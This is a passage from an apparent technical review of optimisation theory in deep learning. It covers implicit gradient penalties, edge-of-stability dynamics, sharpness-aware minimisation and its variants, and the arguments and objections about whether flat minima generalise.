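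That ratio is not specific to the penalty either. Near a minimum with zero loss it is about twice the curvature, so the stability limit alone would make it fall as the learning rate rises. With a batch size of 32, a larger learning rate also strengthens the disagreement term and every other effect of batch noise. Barrett and Dherin found the same trends with full-batch training, so batch noise cannot be the only cause, but the stability limit remains a possible one. Adding the penalty explicitly at a fixed small learning rate tests its effect more directly (see "Effect of the penalty on test accuracy").

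### Limits of the derivation

In a bowl, it is possible to write down exactly which flow the steps of gradient descent follow. Along a direction of curvature λ, the distance to the minimum has to decay at the rate

−ln(1 − ηλ)/η = λ + ηλ²/2 + η²λ³/3 + …

The λ term comes from gradient flow, and ηλ²/2 comes from the gradient penalty. The modified loss leaves out all later terms. These make up about 0.3 per cent of the total when ηλ is 0.1 and about 10 per cent when it is 0.5. When ηλ reaches 1, the series diverges. A single step then lands on the minimum or beyond it, and a smooth downhill path in this direction cannot cross the minimum. Gradient descent remains stable up to ηλ = 2, so it can still work well where the modified loss no longer describes it. This happens in the narrow bowl with η = 0.015, where ηλ is 1.5 in the steep direction.

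The requirement is stricter for minibatches. Smith and colleagues need the error to be small over a whole epoch, so the learning rate times the number of batches, N/B, must be small. They call this "an extreme approximation". Their best learning rate for CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 32 was 1/64, which makes this product about 24 with 50,000 training images. In the MNIST sweeps, with 60,000 images, it ranges from about 0.9 to over 900. The penalty may still have the right general form in these runs, but the proof doesn't cover them.

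### The edge of stability

Full-batch training of neural networks tends to move towards the region where the derivation fails. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows a typical run, in which a small vision transformer was trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate η of 0.01. The largest Hessian eigenvalue rose steadily and reached 2/η = 200 after about 2,900 steps. This rise, called progressive sharpening, is common but not universal. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that it happens only if the level at which the eigenvalue would stabilise is higher than its starting value and the effective learning rate lets it increase.

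Once the eigenvalue passed 200, the weights began to jump from one side of the valley to the other, a little further each time, and the training loss went up. Then the eigenvalue dropped below 200, the oscillations died down, and the cycle began again, whereas on a quadratic loss the oscillations would have kept growing until training diverged. Over the long run the loss kept falling while the eigenvalue stayed near 200.

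The drop happens because the curvature of a real network changes from place to place. Suppose the weights are a distance x from the floor of the valley, along the direction of the largest eigenvalue S. Their loss is higher than on the floor by about ½Sx², so they can lower it by moving to where S is smaller. The gradient accordingly contains the term ½x²∇S, where ∇S is the gradient of the eigenvalue with respect to the weights. This term is the same on both sides of the valley, so it survives the oscillation, while the sideways pulls cancel. Averaged over the oscillations, gradient descent follows

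∇L + ½σ²∇S

where σ² is the mean of x². Cohen and colleagues call the resulting path the central flow. The size of σ² is whatever is needed to cancel the progressive sharpening, so the largest eigenvalue stays at 2/η.

This implicit penalty on curvature itself differs from the gradient-norm penalty. To see which one matters more, Cohen and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with a learning rate of 0.01 and compared its path with three continuous flows. While the largest eigenvalue was below 200, flow on the modified loss followed the network more closely than plain gradient flow, as Barrett and Dherin had predicted. But plain flow was already a good approximation, and the improvement was small. At the edge of stability, both flows drifted far from the network, while the central flow stayed close.

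Cohen and colleagues conclude that most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow comes from oscillations at the edge of stability, and very little from the effect described by the gradient penalty. They trained small networks with smooth activation functions on full batches, so the comparison doesn't settle what happens in SGD. For gradient descent, their result weakens the claim that the implicit gradient penalty is the main reason large learning rates lead to flat minima. In these experiments, large learning rates lead to flatter regions by lowering 2/η, the limit on sharpness.

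The ceiling also makes it harder to interpret experiments that add the penalty explicitly. With γ = 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.01, the largest eigenvalue of the same kind of network levelled off at about 78 instead of 200. The effective curvature λ + γλ² is 200 when λ is 78, so this is the same stability limit that Agarwala and Dauphin observed for SAM. Cohen and colleagues suspect that this lower ceiling, rather than the penalty's effect on a smooth path, explains reports that explicit penalties improve test accuracy.

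Under SGD, the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the full training loss settles below 2/η, and further below it for smaller batches. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, attribute this to batch noise, which adds to the oscillation across the valley, raising σ² and so strengthening the push towards lower curvature. In their formula, the gap below 2/η is proportional to the learning rate times the variance of the gradient noise in the steepest direction, and is smaller when progressive sharpening is faster. They report that the formula agreed with measurements on fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on CIFAR-10.

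Because the noise variance is roughly proportional to 1/B, the gap grows with η/B, the same ratio that controls the disagreement term of Smith and colleagues. Both accounts predict that smaller batches lead to flatter regions, so observing this doesn't favour either one. Only the account of Liao and colleagues applies near the stability limit.

The latest continuous models also cover the start of the oscillations. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, work with pairs of successive positions w and w′ and the function

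L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

Its stationary points are where gradient descent stays still or jumps back and forth between two positions. From this function they derive the central flow and a more detailed model that follows the changing size of the oscillations. In their experiments, both models tracked gradient descent from the stable phase into the edge of stability, and versions for momentum and Adam did the same for those optimisers.

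### Momentum, Adam and normalised steps

Momentum strengthens the implicit gradient penalty considerably. In heavy-ball momentum, each step adds a fraction β of the previous step to the new one, which multiplies the effective learning rate by 1/(1 − β). Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, give the modified equation for this method, which in the notation used here has

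γ = (η/2)(1 + β)/(1 − β)²

With the common value β = 0.9, this is 190 times the penalty of plain gradient descent at the same η. If plain gradient descent uses a learning rate ten times as large, so that both methods move equally fast, momentum's penalty is still 19 times as strong. Cohen and colleagues accept that the gradient penalty might matter for momentum even if it is negligible for plain gradient descent.

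For Adam the sign usually reverses. Two settings control Adam's memory: β₁ for the average of past gradients, and β₂ for the average of their squares, which sets the scale of each weight's step. Away from the end of training, when the derivatives are large compared with a small constant that prevents division by zero, the modified loss is

L + (η/2) [(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) − (1 + β₂)/(1 − β₂)] ‖∇L‖₁

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. The usual settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, make the bracket 19 − 1,999 = −1,980. Adam then behaves as if it received a reward for large gradients. The long memory for squared gradients is responsible. Where a derivative is growing, the remembered size lags behind it and the step is too long, and where it is shrinking, the step is too short. Training therefore moves faster towards places with larger gradients.

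Cattaneo and colleagues trained residual networks, simple convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam. The stronger the predicted reward for large gradients, the worse the networks performed on new data. They suggest that this reward is one reason Adam often finds sharper minima than SGD.

*The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) found that the recommendation depends on batch noise. With large batches, a larger β₂, meaning a longer memory for squared gradients, strengthens the reward for large gradients, so β₁ should be close to β₂. With small, noisy batches, a larger β₂ can instead compensate for the reward, which favours the usual settings. Results from small language models trained until they overfitted, and from a larger run that made only one pass over its data, matched these predictions in direction.

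The bias of normalised gradient descent, whose steps all have the same length α, doesn't fade as the loss falls. In the two-weight model, the calculation from the beginning of this section now gives a factor of

1 − α²/(a² + b²)

for a² − b² at each step. The loss has dropped out, so the shrinking continues even when the weights are bouncing across the floor of the valley. For a fixed α, the effective learning rate α/‖∇L‖ grows without limit as the gradient shrinks, so training never leaves the oscillating regime.

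The steps must eventually shrink for the weights to converge, but if they shrink too quickly, the bias doesn't have time to act. The difference a² − b² goes to zero only if the sum of the squared step lengths is infinite. For y = 1, *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* proves that the weights almost surely converge to one of the two flattest minima, a = b = 1 or a = b = −1, if the steps start small enough and shrink no faster than 1/√k, where k is the number of steps taken. Shrinking the steps more slowly favours flatness over a low loss, so the schedule has to balance the two.

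## Computing the penalty, and its relation to sharpness-aware minimisation

The penalty hidden in ordinary gradient descent costs nothing, but the learning rate fixes its strength. An explicit penalty has its own setting, γ, but its gradient is γ times the Hessian times the gradient of the loss, so each update

w ← w − η(∇L + γH∇L)

needs the product H∇L. There are two common ways to compute that product without writing out the Hessian.

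### Differentiating twice

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, runs the network forwards to get the loss and then applies the chain rule backwards through the layers. The gradient is itself the result of a series of multiplications and additions, so software can apply the chain rule to those too. Drucker and Le Cun used this technique, double backpropagation, for their penalty on input gradients. In a library such as PyTorch it takes three lines of code: compute the gradient while keeping a record of the operations, add up the squares, and backpropagate through the sum.

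Karakida and colleagues counted the matrix multiplications that double backpropagation needs in a fully connected network. An ordinary gradient takes three per layer: one in the forward pass, one to carry the error signal back, and one to turn that signal into derivatives for the layer's weights. Double backpropagation also has to go back through all three, at two multiplications each, for a total of nine per layer. It has to keep the intermediate results of all three in memory as well.

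Both routes are still in use. *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients* (Dash, Abdi and colleagues, 2026) adds the penalty to natural gradient descent, which rescales the gradient using an estimate of the curvature. One of the paper's algorithms uses double backpropagation, and another avoids the extra pass by adjusting the rescaling instead.

### A trial step uphill

The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Moving a short way along ∇L and measuring the change in the gradient therefore gives an estimate of H∇L:

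H∇L ≈ [∇L(w + ε∇L) − ∇L(w)] / ε

The error is roughly proportional to the ascent step ε. The full algorithm is:

1. Take a batch and compute its gradient g₁ at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill to w′ = w + εg₁.
3. Compute the gradient g₂ of the same batch at w′.
4. Go back to w and update w ← w − η[g₁ + (γ/ε)(g₂ − g₁)].

If g₁ and g₂ came from different batches, the difference between the batches, divided by a small ε, would be much larger than the effect of the move. When both use the same batch, the algorithm penalises the norms of the batch gradients, so the penalty includes the disagreement term that Smith and colleagues found in SGD.

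In the two-weight model with x = y = 1, take a = 2 and b = 1. The output is 2 instead of 1, and the gradient is (1, 2). The Hessian has rows (1, 3) and (3, 4), so the exact product H∇L is (7, 11). With ε = 0.1, the uphill point is (2.1, 1.2), where the gradient is (1.824, 3.192). Subtracting (1, 2) and dividing by 0.1 gives (8.24, 11.92) as the estimate of H∇L.

Stepping downhill instead, to (1.9, 0.8), gives an estimate of (5.84, 10.12). The average of the two estimates, (7.04, 11.02), is much closer to the exact product, but computing it requires a third gradient.

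Computing two gradients takes six matrix multiplications per layer, while double backpropagation takes nine. Karakida and colleagues found that training residual networks of 18 to 152 layers on an NVIDIA A100 processor was more than twice as fast with the finite difference as with double backpropagation. This is a larger speedup than expected from the number of multiplications, and they caution that running times depend heavily on hardware and software.

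A very small ε makes the estimate worse again, because computers store numbers to limited precision. With ε = 0.0001 in the example, the two gradients differ by only about 0.001, and dividing by ε multiplies any rounding error in them by 10,000. Karakida and colleagues saw this instability in practice, and Zhao and colleagues also warn about it.

A training method called flooding performs the same calculation without anyone having designed it to. It sets a target level for the training loss and climbs uphill whenever the loss is below it. Suppose one step climbs from w to w′ = w + η∇L(w), which is above the level, and the next descends from there. The net movement is

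−η[∇L(w′) − ∇L(w)] ≈ −η²H∇L(w)

The ordinary gradient cancels, leaving a step on the penalty alone, with γ = ε = η. Karakida and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a flood level of 0.05. The gradient norm began to fall around the tenth epoch, when the loss neared that level, and it ended lower in runs with larger learning rates.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

When γ = ε, g₁ drops out of step 4 and the update is w ← w − ηg₂. In the example, this update would move the weights from (2, 1) against the gradient at (2.1, 1.2). It is almost the SAM update, although SAM came from a different objective.

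Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, wanted weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. They therefore minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ:

max L(w + e) over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ

This equals L(w) plus the worst-case rise, so the objective contains a measure of sharpness. Finding the true maximum at every step would be expensive, and they make two approximations. For small ρ, L(w + e) is close to L(w) + e·∇L, which is largest when e points along the gradient. So they take e = ρu, where u = ∇L/‖∇L‖ is the gradient scaled to length 1. The loss at w + ρu then depends on w both directly and through u, and they ignore the dependence through u. The result is

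w ← w − η∇L(w + ρu)

which takes two gradients per update.

To leading order, the ignored part is proportional to ρ²/‖∇L‖, so it should matter only when the gradient is small. When Foret and colleagues trained a wide residual network with and without this part, the two update directions were nearly the same for the first half of training and diverged towards the end. Training without it gave the lower test error, which they could not explain. Taking up to five uphill steps solved SAM's stated objective more accurately, finding points of higher loss late in training, but hardly changed the test error on CIFAR-10.

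Zhao and colleagues arrived at the same update from the penalty. They penalise the gradient norm without squaring it. With μ for the strength of their penalty, the loss is L + μ‖∇L‖ and its gradient is ∇L + μHu. An uphill move of length ρ gives the estimate

Hu ≈ [∇L(w + ρu) − ∇L(w)] / ρ

Substituting this, and writing g₁ and g₂ for the gradients at w and w + ρu, turns the update direction into

(1 − α)g₁ + αg₂, with α = μ/ρ

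The mixing weight α is 0 for ordinary training and 1 for SAM. SAM is therefore a penalty on the unsquared gradient norm in which a single number, ρ, sets both the strength of the penalty and the length of the uphill move. Zhao and colleagues first tune ρ with α = 1, then tune α separately, and report that SAM is not the best setting (see "Effect of the penalty on test accuracy").

| Method | Uphill point | Update direction | Penalty, to first order |
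|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-difference gradient regularisation | w + ε∇L | g₁ + (γ/ε)(g₂ − g₁) | (γ/2)‖∇L‖² |
| Unnormalised SAM | w + ε∇L | g₂ | (ε/2)‖∇L‖² |
| Zhao and colleagues | w + ρu | (1 − α)g₁ + αg₂ | αρ‖∇L‖ |
| SAM | w + ρu | g₂ | ρ‖∇L‖ |

The gradient of the unsquared penalty is μH∇L/‖∇L‖, so the penalty acts like a squared one with γ = μ/‖∇L‖. With μ = 0.05, the default Foret and colleagues recommend for ρ, the equivalent γ is 0.005 when the gradient norm is 10 and 0.5 when it is 0.1. Relative to a squared penalty with fixed γ, the unsquared penalty therefore gets stronger as the gradient shrinks near a minimum.

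Monzio Compagnoni, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *An SDE for Modeling SAM*, proved a version of this correspondence for training on random batches. When ρ is of the order of the square root of the learning rate, SAM behaves like SGD on the loss plus ρ times the average norm of the batch gradients. For the unnormalised version, the added term is ρ/2 times the average squared norm. When ρ is only of the order of the learning rate, both behave essentially like SGD. They also found that the uphill step adds noise, which the penalty does not account for. This noise grows with the curvature and makes training more likely to leave sharp minima.

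### What normalising the uphill step changes

Many theoretical papers drop the normalisation because it complicates the mathematics. Dai, Ahn and Sra (2023) showed in *The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that dropping it changes the method's behaviour.

The normalised version is more stable. The narrow bowl from earlier shows this, with curvature 100 along a, a learning rate of 0.015 and a start on the a axis. Plain gradient descent converges, but unnormalised SAM with ε = 0.01 multiplies a by −2 at every step, so it diverges. Normalised SAM with ρ = 0.01 changes a positive a to −0.5a − 0.015 and a negative a to −0.5a + 0.015. It ends up jumping between 0.03 and −0.03, so it neither converges to the minimum nor diverges. The gradient norm at those points is 3, so the equivalent γ is 0.01/3 and the effective curvature λ + γλ² is 133⅓. Multiplying this by the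 learning rate gives exactly 2, the stability limit. Dai and colleagues proved that for bowl-shaped losses, normalised SAM stays near the minimum whenever gradient descent with the same learning rate would converge.

Normalisation also lets training keep moving along a valley after the loss has almost reached zero. In the two-weight model with x = 1, the squared penalty shrinks a² − b² at a rate proportional to the loss, so its effect dies out. Normalised SAM moves uphill by a distance ρ however small the gradient is, so near the valley floor it shrinks a² − b² at a rate of about 2ρ², regardless of the loss. This drift is slow, taking about 2,000 steps to reduce the difference by a factor of e when ρ = 0.05 and the learning rate is 0.1.

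Dai and colleagues observed this drift on a matrix-recovery problem with more weights than necessary. Once the training loss was near zero, gradient descent and unnormalised SAM stopped moving, while normalised SAM continued to lower the test loss. On a two-weight loss whose minima lie along both axes and are flattest at the origin, normalised SAM moved along the axis to the origin, while the other two methods stopped short of it.

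The drift does not simply follow from SAM's stated objective. Around a minimum, the worst-case rise in loss is along the steepest direction, but SAM moves along the current gradient, which may point elsewhere. In the narrow bowl, a network displaced only along b moves uphill along b, where a move of 0.1 from the bottom raises the loss by 0.005, compared with 0.5 along the steepest direction. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) proves that minimising the rise in the worst direction and minimising the rise along the gradient favour different minima. In full-batch training, SAM still reduces the largest eigenvalue, because its oscillations line the gradient up with the steepest direction. With batches of one example, it reduces the trace instead. These results assume small steps near a valley of minima, and other proofs show that SAM can end at a sharp minimum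 (see "Tests of the link between flatness and generalisation").

The fixed length of the uphill step is a drawback near saddles. When the weights are within a distance ρ of a saddle, along a direction in which the loss curves downwards, the step crosses to the other side, and the gradient computed there pushes the weights back towards the saddle. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues found that SAM can linger near saddles for this reason but eventually escapes, whereas the unnormalised version can settle at one if its uphill step is too large.

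### What a large uphill step adds

With a large ε, the finite difference is a poor estimate of H∇L, but it is exactly equal to something else. Karakida and colleagues point out that

[∇L(w + ε∇L) − ∇L(w)] / ε = (1/ε) ∫₀^ε H(w + s∇L)∇L ds

The right-hand side is the average Hessian along the line from w to the uphill point, multiplied by the gradient at w. In the two-weight example, the product is (7, 11) at the start of the line and (9.52, 12.86) at the end, and its average is (8.24, 11.92). A larger ε makes the line longer, so the average includes curvature further from w. In a linear model the Hessian is the same everywhere, so ε makes no difference.

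In the two-weight model, let r = ab − 1 be the output error at w, and r′ the error at the uphill point. The exact penalty moves the weights towards the flattest minimum by shrinking a² − b² at the relative rate 2γr². The finite difference shrinks it at the relative rate 2γrr′. At a = 2, b = 1, r is 1 and r′ is 1.52, so the finite difference shrinks it 52 per cent faster than the exact penalty does. A downhill trial step gives r′ = 0.52, which makes the rate roughly half that of the exact penalty.

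Over a whole run with a small γ, the difference a² − b² is multiplied by

exp(−2γ[∫r² dt + εr₀²/2 + …])

where r₀ is the error at the start of training. The term in ε depends only on r₀ because r² falls at the rate 2r²(a² + b²) under plain flow, which is twice the extra pull that the uphill step adds per unit of ε.

Karakida and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the diagonal linear network, where a smaller scale √(w₊w₋) leads to sparser solutions. The finite-difference penalty multiplies that scale by

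exp(−γ(c₀ + εc₁ + ε²c₂))

Here c₀ is the integral of squared errors that the exact penalty also produces, and c₁ is half the square of the input-weighted errors at the start. Neither can be negative, so an uphill step strengthens the bias towards sparse solutions and a downhill step weakens it, as long as ε is small enough for c₂ not to matter. The proof also needs the weights and the total training loss over the run to stay bounded. An earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022), analysed unnormalised SAM on the same kind of network. Its analysis corresponds to γ = ε with only the c₀ term.

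Karakida and colleagues checked this on a sparse regression problem with 100 inputs and 50 examples. As the uphill step grew, the scale, the test loss and the largest Hessian eigenvalue all fell, and the solutions became sparser. Beyond a certain point the scale rose slightly, which fits the negative values of c₂ they measured, and at still larger steps training diverged. Uphill steps of about 0.1 also gave image classifiers better test accuracy than the exact gradient did. The finite difference is thus a different regulariser from the penalty it approximates, and experiments with one do not automatically apply to the other.

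The loss function also matters. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, studied diagonal networks trained as classifiers with the logistic loss, which never quite reaches zero. With normalised SAM, if the loss approaches zero, the network eventually relies on the same inputs as with gradient descent. Early in training, however, it relies more on the weaker inputs, which they attribute to the normalisation. They also studied a variant that moves every weight by the same amount ρ. In a two-layer network trained on one example, that variant drives the weights for an input to zero if they start below ρ, because the uphill move carries them past zero, where the gradient has the opposite sign. A large uphill step can therefore change which inputs the network uses at all, so it does not act like a small penalty on the gradient norm.

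### Gradient norm aware minimisation

To fill the gap in the Lipschitz argument, Zhang and colleagues penalise the steepest slope nearby. They define first-order flatness as

R(w) = ρ · max ‖∇L(w′)‖ over all w′ within a distance ρ of w

and add a multiple of R to the loss. At the bottom of the narrow bowl, with ρ = 0.1, the steepest gradient within reach has norm 10, so R is 1. For the round bowl, R is 0.6. Dividing by ρ² gives 100 and 60, the largest Hessian eigenvalues. This relation is exact at any minimum where the loss is quadratic within the distance ρ.

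R is also never smaller than the worst-case rise that SAM tries to reduce, because the loss can't rise by more than the distance times the steepest slope on the way. At the bottom of a bowl, R is exactly twice that rise, so for small ρ the two objectives rank minima the same way. The rankings can differ only over distances at which the loss stops being quadratic. For example, a neighbourhood with many narrow dips can have the same highest loss as one with a single broad valley, but it has steeper slopes and so a larger R.

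Zhang and colleagues argue that such neighbourhoods are common. They trained three ResNet18 models with SAM on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and sampled the loss at ten points along random lines of length 0.1. Most of the lines contained more than one local minimum. The count does not measure how deep these minima were, so it is weak evidence that they matter.

Their algorithm, gradient norm aware minimisation (GAM), estimates the maximum with a single move, as SAM does:

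1. Compute f = Hu at w, the direction in which the gradient norm rises fastest.
2. Move a distance ρ along f.
3. Compute Hu at that point, and add a multiple of it to the ordinary gradient at w.

Multiplying by H turns the move towards the steep directions. In the narrow bowl at a = 0.001, b = 0.1, the gradient is (0.1, 0.1), so SAM moves equally far along both axes. The vector f is proportional to (100, 1), so GAM moves almost entirely along a. If a is exactly zero, neither method moves in the steep direction. Setting the move in step 2 to zero while keeping the strength fixed turns GAM into the penalty of Zhao and colleagues.

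The two Hessian products make GAM slow. With ResNet18, it processed images at about a quarter of the speed of SGD, compared with half for SAM. Using GAM on only one step in ten kept about three quarters of SGD's speed and nearly all of the gain in test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also give a version that replaces each product with a difference of two gradients, so each update needs four gradients. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace were both lower with SGD plus GAM than with SGD or SAM alone.

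## Why flat minima are expected to generalise, and the rescaling objection

Methods such as GAM can lower the curvature where training ends. This helps on new data only if flatter minima generalise better, and researchers usually give one of three reasons to expect that. A flat minimum takes fewer digits to describe. Its loss rises less if the loss on new data is a slightly displaced copy of the training loss. It also gives a smaller upper bound on the loss on new data. Dinh and colleagues objected that rescaling the weights can change a network's sharpness enormously without changing any of its outputs.

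### Description length

The minimum description length principle ranks models by the total number of bits needed to write down the model and correct its errors. Hinton and van Camp applied it to neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), where the model is the list of weights. Among networks that fit the training data equally well, the principle favours the one whose weights take the fewest bits. Weights at a flat minimum take fewer bits because they can be rounded more coarsely without increasing the error much.

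A counting argument explains why a short description should help a network on new data. Suppose a network mislabels 5 per cent of all possible images. The chance that it gets 50,000 randomly chosen training images right is 0.95⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 2³⁷⁰⁰. If we choose a code for describing networks before seeing the data, only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ networks have descriptions of 1,000 bits, so almost certainly none of the inaccurate ones fits the training set. A 1,000-bit network that fits it is therefore very likely to be accurate. The guarantee disappears above about 3,700 bits, and ResNet18 takes 11.7 million bits even at one bit per weight. For networks of that size, the argument is a reason to prefer shorter descriptions, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be short enough.

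Hochreiter and Schmidhuber encode each weight by starting with an interval that contains every permitted value, cutting it in half, and writing 1 or 0 for the half that contains the weight. They repeat this until the remaining interval lies within the weight's tolerance, the range over which the weight can vary without noticeably changing the outputs. Each halving adds one bit, so a weight with twice the tolerance needs about one bit fewer.

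In the two-weight model with x = y = 1, this code gives the minima (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) the same length, although the second is fifty times as sharp. If the output may vary by up to 0.1, each weight has a tolerance of 0.05 at (1, 1). At (10, 0.1), a has a tolerance of 0.5 and b a tolerance of 0.005, so a takes 3.3 fewer bits than at (1, 1) and b takes 3.3 more.

The two changes no longer cancel when layers differ in size. If a hidden unit has 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one leaves the network's output unchanged but shortens the code by 99 bits. The saving disappears if the starting intervals scale with the weights, which amounts to measuring precision in significant digits instead of decimal places.

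Classical description-length theory also assumes a single best setting of the weights, with positive curvature in every direction, whereas neural networks have valleys of nearly equivalent settings. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) developed a code for this case that gives a network a shorter description when its nearly equivalent settings fill more of weight space. For large N, the leading term in the description length is c log N, where N is the number of examples and c, the learning coefficient, measures how fast the volume of these settings shrinks as the tolerance for equivalence tightens.

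In a bowl, c is half the number of curved directions, whatever their curvatures. With 50,000 examples, each curved direction adds about 7.8 bits. Making one direction a hundred times as curved adds only 3.3 bits, however many examples there are. The number of flat directions therefore matters more than the curvature of the others. Every point on the two-weight model's curve of minima has one flat direction, so lowering the trace there does not affect the leading term.

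Urdshals and colleagues found that Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights were generally harder to compress when their estimates of c were larger. For compression by rounding the weights, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. These results support the connection between volume and description length, but they do not concern performance on new data.

### The shifted landscape

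Many papers use a picture to explain why flat minima are expected to generalise. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) drew the training loss as a curve with one flat and one sharp minimum, and the test loss as a similar curve shifted slightly sideways. The two losses are nearly equal at the flat minimum, but the test loss is much higher than the training loss at the sharp one.

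*ZENITH* (2026) turns the picture into an inequality. If the test loss at a minimum w equals the training loss at a nearby point w + Δ, then to second order

L_test(w) − L(w) ≤ ½ λ_max ‖Δ‖²

where λ_max is the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Because this covers every direction of Δ, it can rank minima wrongly for any particular displacement. The narrow bowl has a larger λ_max than the round one, but a shift along its shallow axis raises the loss less than the same shift in the round bowl.

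Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, include the direction. They assume that every minimum of the training loss has a minimum of the test loss nearby. If s is the displacement between the two and C is the Hessian of the test loss at its own minimum, then

L_test(w) ≈ L_test(w + s) + ½ sᵀCs

Only the curvature along s matters, but s is unknown during training, so the recommended approach is to reduce the curvature in every direction. The formula's first term, the lowest test loss nearby, can be higher at a flatter minimum and cancel the gain from lower curvature.

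The argument for flat minima holds only if the shift is about as long at flat minima as at sharp ones. In the two-weight model, suppose the correct answer is 1 in training and 1.1 in testing, so that the test minima lie on the curve ab = 1.1. The nearest test minimum is about 0.07 from (1, 1) but only 0.01 from (10, 0.1). The sharper minimum has about fifty times the curvature and one seventh of the shift, so the test loss is 0.005 at both.

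The approximation also requires a small shift, so it is hard to apply to the worse ResNet18 of Liu and colleagues, which classified every training image correctly but only 56 per cent of the test images. A shift large enough to cause that gap could easily go beyond the region where second derivatives describe the loss.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes a version of the argument for classifiers. Changing the weights moves the boundaries between classes. If small changes leave every training example on the correct side, the boundaries must be some distance from the examples, so new examples close to the old ones are likely to be classified correctly too. But how far a given change in the weights moves a boundary also depends on the scale of the weights, so a sharp network's boundaries can be as far from the examples as a flat network's.

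### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory extends the counting argument to networks with random weights. Take trained weights w and add random noise e, with standard deviation σ in each weight. Before seeing the data, choose a reference distribution over weights, the prior. Foret and colleagues start from the following result, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training examples, for a loss between 0 and 1:

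E[L_new(w + e)] ≤ E[L(w + e)] + √((KL + ln(N/δ)) / (2(N − 1)))

Here E is the average over the noise, and L_new is the average loss over the distribution the data come from. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the noisy weights is from the prior. If the prior is a normal distribution centred at zero with the same σ as the noise, then KL = ‖w‖²/(2σ²).

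The first term on the right is the training loss plus the average-case rise. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) recommends judging this rise, which it calls "expected sharpness", together with the divergence. Increasing the noise raises the first term and lowers the divergence. A flat minimum improves the bound because it allows more noise, and so a lower divergence, for the same rise in loss.

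Near a minimum, the average rise is ½σ² times the Hessian trace. If the rise may be 0.01, the largest permitted noise gives

KL = 25 × ‖w‖² × trace

so a quarter of the trace, at the same weight norm, gives a quarter of the divergence. With 50,000 examples, the square root stays below 0.1 only if the divergence is less than about 1,000, which requires ‖w‖² times the trace to be less than about 40. Bounds of this kind can be useful with better choices of noise and prior. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) credits PAC-Bayes theory with some of the first tight bounds for deep learning.

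The bound behind SAM is much weaker. For a network with n weights, Foret and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L_new(w) ≤ max L(w + e) + √([n ln(1 + (‖w‖²/ρ²)(1 + √(ln N/n))²) + 4 ln(N/δ) + …] / (N − 1))

where the maximum is over all moves of length at most ρ, and the dots stand for terms that grow only logarithmically. The theorem also assumes that adding random noise to the weights does not lower the loss on new data on average. Foret and colleagues expect this to hold at the end of training, but not for arbitrary weights.

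The number of weights multiplies the first logarithm. They note in their proof that the right-hand side exceeds 1, and so gives no information, once ‖w‖² is greater than ρ²(exp(4N/n) − 1). For ResNet18 and 50,000 images, this happens when the norm of the weights exceeds 0.13ρ. The bound is therefore useful only if the weights are so small that a move of length ρ could set them all to zero. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, also point out that SAM's bounds depend on the number of weights and may be vacuous in many cases.

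The bound grows with the number of weights because a short move is spread over all of them. Random noise of total length 0.05, the default for ρ, changes each of 11.7 million weights by only about 0.000015, and specifying every weight that precisely makes the divergence enormous. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) gives a bound that uses the largest Hessian eigenvalue, but it also grows with the number of weights. It replaces the trace with n times the largest eigenvalue, although Cooper's theorem implies that most eigenvalues of a large interpolating network are zero.

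The theorem supports SAM's worst-case objective less than the objective's form suggests. The proof first bounds the average loss under noise, then replaces that average with the larger worst-case loss. Foret and colleagues also replaced the bound's whole square-root term with an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights, because the term's form depends heavily on details of the proof. The theorem motivated the algorithm but gives no useful guarantee for networks trained with SAM.

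### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues start from a property of the rectifier, or ReLU, the activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. In a ReLU network, one can therefore multiply all the weights of a layer by α and divide those of the next layer by α, and every output stays the same for every input. (Biases, the constants added at each unit, need a matching adjustment.)

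The derivatives do change. The gradient with respect to the first layer is divided by α, and the gradient with respect to the second is multiplied by α. In the Hessian, the block for the first layer is divided by α², the block for the second is multiplied by α², and the mixed block stays the same. As α varies, the common measures of sharpness respond as follows:

- **Largest eigenvalue and trace.** Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has equivalents, with the same outputs, for which both are as large as one likes.
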